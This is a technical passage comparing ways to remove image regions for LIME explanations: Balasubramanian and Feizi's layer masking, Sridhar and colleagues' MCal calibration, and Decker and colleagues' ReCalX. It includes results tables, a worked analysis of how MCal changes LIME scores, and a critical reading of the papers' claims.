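Balasubramanian and Feizi's own method, layer masking, needs no inpainter. It carries the mask through the network together with the image and repairs the borders of the gaps at every layer. For a layer whose filters cover *k* by *k* positions, the software takes these steps:

1. It sets all masked positions to zero.
2. It gives each masked position that touches a visible one the average of its visible neighbours. It does this *k* times, treating newly filled positions as visible each time, so that a border of width *k* grows into the gap.
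3. It runs the layer with its original weights.
4. It computes the mask for the next layer. A position counts as visible if its filter window contained at least one visible position.

The padding in step 2 deals with false edges. The small edge filter from the discussion of black fills gave a response of 0.6 where black met grass. With padding, the masked pixel next to the grass has the same brightness as the grass, so the filter's response is 0.

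Near its end, ResNet-50 averages each feature over the whole image. Layer masking averages only over the visible positions, so the removed regions don't dilute the result. ResNet-50 also has shortcuts that add a block's input to its output. When the two are added, layer masking keeps a position visible only if it is visible in both the input and the output, which keeps the visible area from spreading within a block.

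However, the rule in step 4 is lenient about what counts as visible. An isolated gap of 16 by 16 pixels corresponds to 4 by 4 positions after ResNet-50's first filters and the pooling step that follows them, and only one of those 16 positions still counts as masked. The other 15 count as visible, although their values come partly from padding.

Layer masking needs good padding. Balasubramanian and Feizi compared ways of removing regions by ResNet-50's accuracy, averaged over all stages of removal and over several segmentations and removal orders. Black fill scored 0.39, grey fill 0.44, layer masking with zeros in place of the padding 0.45, and the full method 0.56. Nearly all of the gain over grey therefore depends on the padding. They also tried partial convolution, an inpainting method that strengthens the signal at the edges of gaps. With random squares, it scored 0.19, hardly better than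 black fill on the same squares.

In layer masking, the padded values come only from visible pixels, so two photos that agree in the visible segments get the same score. This method therefore meets the definition of removal, unlike blur. The shape of the mask can still affect the score because it determines where the padding goes.

### Evidence for layer masking

With layer masking, ResNet-50 stayed above 70% accuracy on ImageNet when up to half of an image's 16-by-16 patches were removed at random. Its accuracy averaged 58% over all stages of removal, compared with 24% for grey patches and 18% for black ones. DeiT, a vision transformer with a more demanding training recipe, still did better.

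Balasubramanian and Feizi also tested how much a mask's outline reveals about the object it hides. They covered the main object in each photo with a mask of exactly its shape. Then they cut the mask into four quarters, moved each to the opposite corner, and ran the network again. The rearranged mask covers as much of the image but no longer has the object's outline. Compared with black or grey masks, layer masking gave ResNet-50 the lowest average accuracy when the mask followed the object and the highest when the mask was rearranged. This suggests that the network relied less on the outline with layer masking.

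They then ran LIME on 512 photos with 500 masks each, removed the 20 highest-scoring segments from each photo and measured the classifier's remaining accuracy. Lower accuracy indicates a better explanation.

| How LIME removed segments | Quickshift superpixels | Squares of 16 by 16 pixels | SLIC superpixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Grey | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Layer masking | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

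The ablation test removed segments by filling them with grey, which should favour LIME with grey, but LIME with layer masking did better with every kind of segment. This is strong evidence that the layer-masking explanations found regions that matter to ResNet-50. The evidence would be stronger if the test had also removed segments in a random order for comparison.

The small number of masks may have contributed. With about 200 segments, LIME had only two or three masks for each coefficient, and a network that reacts to the pattern of blanks adds noise to every query. More masks might therefore improve explanations that use black or grey fill more than those that use layer masking.

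The scores from layer masking also matched the object's outline better. For squares, their cosine similarity to the outline was 0.25, up from 0.08 with grey. This makes the explanations more plausible, though not necessarily more faithful.

Some networks do better without layer masking. A ResNet-50 trained on images that included grey patches averaged 0.72 when random squares were turned grey and 0.61 with layer masking. For EfficientNet, the figures were 0.66 and 0.56. These networks have learned to handle grey patches but were not trained on padded gaps. The choice of method should therefore depend on how the network was trained.

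Layer masking needs no training, but it needs the network's code and weights, and someone has to write a masked version of each type of layer. It cannot be used on a classifier that only returns scores through a website.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

MCal, the method that Sridhar and colleagues propose, works on the output alone. The classifier scores a masked copy x′ as usual and returns a list of logits *z*, one per class. A small correction then turns them into new logits:

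R(z) = W·z + b

For *m* classes, *W* is an *m* by *m* table of numbers and *b* is a list of *m* numbers, so each new logit is a weighted sum of all the old ones plus a constant. The brain scans have four classes (three kinds of tumor and "no tumor"), so the correction has 4 · 4 + 4 = 20 numbers to learn.

To find them, one collects many complete images *x* with masked copies x′ and minimises

average of −log [ probability that softmax(W·z(x′) + b) gives to the class predicted for x ]

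The correction is meant to make the scores on a masked copy give the classifier's original answer. The classifier stays frozen, so the software can compute all the logits once and reuse them. Sridhar and colleagues tested different training set sizes, and every fit took five seconds or less.

They prove that this loss is convex in *W* and *b*, so any local minimum is also a global one, and training can't get stuck in a poor solution as it can with a deep network. The fit is therefore as good as a linear correction can make it on the training data, but the proof doesn't show that a linear correction is enough or that LIME's rankings improve.

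Because the bias depends on the level of masking, Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate calibrator for each level. For images, they fitted sixteen calibrators and used the one with the closest masking level for each masked copy.

### The comparison with other remedies

Sridhar and colleagues compared MCal with other remedies on a ViT-B/16, a mid-sized vision transformer. The table shows missingness bias as a divergence in nats, where lower is better.

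| | No remedy (black) | Mean colour | Mask training | Attention masking | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.116 | 0.127 | 0.007 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.165 | 0.202 | 0.009 |
| Breast tissue | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.022 | 0.154 | 0.186 | 0.166 | 0.004 |

Temperature scaling and vector scaling are standard ways to correct a classifier's confidence. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number, while vector scaling multiplies each logit by its own factor and adds its own constant. Sridhar and colleagues found that MCal had the lowest bias on two of the three image datasets and all five text and tabular datasets they tested.

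The comparison with mask training favored MCal, because MCal had a separate calibrator for each level of masking while the retrained network had to handle all levels at once. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that MCal usually did worse than mask training when it had only one calibrator.

The table's temperature scaling column should equal its first column, because dividing all logits by the same positive number can't change which is largest, and the divergence depends only on the predicted classes. For images the two columns differ by at most 0.005, which may reflect different random masks. But on one set of medical questions the paper gives 0.189 without a remedy and 0.781 with temperature scaling. No positive temperature could cause that difference, so something else must have differed between the two measurements.

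Attention masking is the token-dropping approach of Jain and colleagues, who wrote in 2022 that transformers make it possible to avoid missingness bias. It left 82% of the bias on the breast tissue images and 88% on the chest X-rays, and on brain scans it produced more bias than black patches did. So their claim doesn't hold for every transformer and every kind of image.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. Jain and colleagues used a smaller transformer and the varied photos of ImageNet, while Sridhar and colleagues used similar-looking scans with few classes. Part of the shift on scans may be legitimate, because masking can hide the tumor. Brain scans also have black backgrounds, so a black patch may look more natural there than in an everyday photo. Finally, Jain and colleagues mostly compared the transformer with a ResNet-50, and it can be much less biased than that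 model and still have some bias.

### What one calibrator does to LIME scores

A lower divergence doesn't reveal what happens to the explanation. For a single calibrator and LIME on logits, one can work this out exactly.

LIME's regression is linear in the classifier's scores. Once the masks, weights and penalty are fixed, each LIME score is a fixed weighted sum of the scores on the masked copies. Doubling those scores doubles the LIME scores, and adding two lists of scores adds their LIME scores. MCal makes the new logit for class *k* a weighted sum of the old logits, so the same must hold for the explanations:

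**new LIME score of segment j for class k = Σ over classes c of W(k, c) · (old LIME score of segment j for class c)**

The constant b(k) raises every masked copy's score equally, so it ends up in the intercept. This holds for least squares and ridge regression with the same masks, although ridge regression's penalty on the intercept shifts a tiny part of the constant into the LIME scores. It does not hold if the lasso first selects which segments to keep.

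For example, in a classifier with the classes "tumor" and "healthy", MCal might correct the tumor logit by subtracting half the healthy logit.

| | Old score for "tumor" | Old score for "healthy" | New score for "tumor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 1.0 | −0.2 | 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.1 |
| Patch B | 0.8 | −1.0 | 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 |

The correction reverses the ranking. It uses only the existing explanations for the two classes, so there is no need to run LIME again.

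A single MCal calibrator helps LIME only where a fixed mixture of the classes can cancel the distortion. If black patches push every masked copy towards "healthy" by the same amount, *b* can undo the push and the divergence may fall a lot, but the LIME scores don't change. If the snout has no effect on any logit because the blanks overwhelm the network, mixing the classes can't restore its effect.

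Another problem with logits is that many solutions give identical probabilities, although Sridhar and colleagues take convexity to mean that training always reaches the same one. In the example, adding the old healthy logit to both new logits leaves the loss unchanged, because adding the same amount to every class doesn't change softmax's output. The new tumor logit is then the old tumor logit plus half the old healthy logit, which gives patch A 0.9 and patch B 0.3 and reverses the ranking again. The version the user gets can depend on where training starts. Explaining the tumor logit minus the healthy logit avoids this problem, because the added part cancels.

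The formula fails for probabilities because softmax is nonlinear, so a new probability isn't a fixed mixture of the old ones. LIME then has to run again on the corrected classifier, and *b* can affect the result.

It also fails for separate calibrators, because different masked copies get different mixtures. The error may be small in practice. With 196 patches, about two thirds of LIME's masks are closest to the one-half level, and nearly all the others are closest to the levels on either side. If the three calibrators have similar tables *W*, the LIME scores stay close to a fixed mixture. If their constants rise or fall steadily with the share removed, every segment's score shifts by about the same amount and the ranking does not change.

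### A target that ignores hidden evidence

MCal trains its calibrator to predict the class the classifier gave the complete image, even when the mask has hidden all the evidence for that class. Suppose 80 of 100 scans contain a tumor, each small enough to fit in one patch, and the masks hide half of the tumors. A perfect classifier answers "tumor" for the 40 masked scans where the tumor is still visible and "healthy" for the other 60. But it answered "tumor" for 40 of those 60 when they were complete. If the classifier's logits don't distinguish those 40 from the 20 healthy scans, the calibrator minimizes its loss by giving all 60 a tumor probability of 40/60, or about 0.67.

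The corrected classifier labels all 100 masked scans "tumor", including 60 that show no tumor. The divergence nevertheless improves from 0.38 to 0.22 nats. In an explanation of the probability, the score of a patch with a tumor falls from 1 to about 0.33, because the classifier still assigns "tumor" a high probability when that patch is removed.

This behaviour can be defended because the corrected probability estimates what the classifier would have output for the complete image, given what is still visible. That is close to averaging the output over everything the removed regions could contain, which Covert and colleagues regard as the right way to remove a feature. The corrected probability is less suitable for someone who wants to know how the classifier responds to the visible part alone.

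The same training target makes Sridhar and colleagues' evidence for better explanations harder to interpret. They ran LIME on brain scans with a single calibrator, kept only the top 5 or 10 patches, and found that the score for the original class fell less than without MCal. It also fell less when they removed the top patches, which they count as robustness. But the calibrator is trained to recover the original class from masked scans, so both drops should shrink even if LIME ranks the patches no better. Comparing LIME's ranking with a random one on the corrected classifier would separate this effect from any improvement in the ranking.

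MCal did not reduce accuracy on complete images much. Sridhar and colleagues note that it learns from the classifier's own predictions, so it can also learn the classifier's mistakes. This seems right for explanations, which are meant to show what the classifier does, including its mistakes.

A correction for ImageNet's 1000 classes would have 1,001,000 parameters and could overfit if trained on too few images. Sridhar and colleagues suggest either penalizing large parameter values or only rescaling each logit separately. Rescaling each logit separately doesn't mix classes, so with a single calibrator and a positive scaling factor, LIME on logits would rank the segments exactly as before.

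### Making the probabilities honest

In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) found and corrected a different fault, which is that common image classifiers are badly calibrated on the masked copies that explanation methods use. A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that it is right 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 70%.

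To reduce the distortion, ReCalX divides the logits by a temperature before softmax, with a different temperature for each range of masking levels. It fits the temperatures to the true labels of masked images, using 200 images with 10 masked copies per level. If the classifier outputs only probabilities, their logarithms can replace the logits, because the two differ only by a constant that doesn't affect softmax.

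In the earlier example of the half-black flatworm photo, hiding the worm lowered the probability of "flatworm" only from 0.0067 to 0.0003. With a temperature of 5, the probability falls from 0.27 to 0.17, which gives LIME a much larger difference to fit. "Maze" is still the most likely class whether or not the worm is hidden, because a temperature doesn't change the order of the classes. For the same reason, ReCalX can't reduce missingness bias as Sridhar and colleagues measure it. If LIME explains logits instead of probabilities, a single temperature only divides all its scores by the same number.

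Decker and colleagues support the method with two main theorems. One concerns how much a set of visible features lowers the classifier's average loss, compared with an input whose features have all been altered:

drop in loss = bias of the fully altered input + information in the prediction − calibration error

The information term measures how much the prediction reveals about the true class. Poor calibration can therefore make useful features look less useful, at least on average over a dataset.

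The other theorem covers single explanations, including LIME's. It says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared difference between the actual scores and those of a perfectly calibrated classifier is at most

2 · (largest calibration error over all masks) + √(8 · ln(1/δ))

This guarantee is too loose to be useful. For 95% confidence, the square root alone is 4.9. With equal weights and enough masks, a LIME score for a probability lies between −1 and 1, so the squared difference can't exceed 4. The bound would be above that maximum even if the calibration error were zero.

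The evidence for ReCalX is therefore experimental. Decker and colleagues report that it made explanations more robust and better at identifying features that matter for overall performance. An earlier version of their paper, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), reports better agreement with human judgement and better localisation of objects, though a plausible explanation can score well on both measures even if it isn't faithful.

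### Choosing a method

Limited access to the classifier rules out some methods, and how the network was trained may rule out layer masking. These studies don't rank the methods. Sridhar and colleagues compared MCal with a mean-colour fill and attention masking, but not with inpainting or layer masking. They also used medical images, whereas the tests of inpainting and layer masking used ordinary photos.

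For a standard convolutional network whose code is available, layer masking looks like the best choice because its explanations did better in a removal test that used another method's fill. If only the scores are available, LIME-G is worth its running time for photos the inpainter can handle. MCal takes little enough computation to try in most cases, but users should compare the new explanations with the old ones for every class before concluding that it improved them.

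| Method | Access needed | Cost | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME-G | The classifier's scores, and an inpainter suited to the images | About 0.2 seconds of GPU time per masked copy | Agarwal and Nguyen: deletion score improved from 0.136 to 0.117 on ImageNet |
| Layer masking | Code and weights of a convolutional network | A masked version of each type of layer, no training | Balasubramanian and Feizi: accuracy after removing LIME's top 20 squares was 0.33, against 0.61 with grey |
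| MCal | Logits for all classes on complete and masked images | Seconds of fitting for each calibrator | Sridhar and colleagues: bias fell from 0.12–0.19 nats to below 0.01 on three sets of medical images |
| ReCalX | Logits or probabilities for all classes, and some labelled images | Fitting one temperature per range of masking levels | Decker and colleagues: more robust explanations on image and tabular data |
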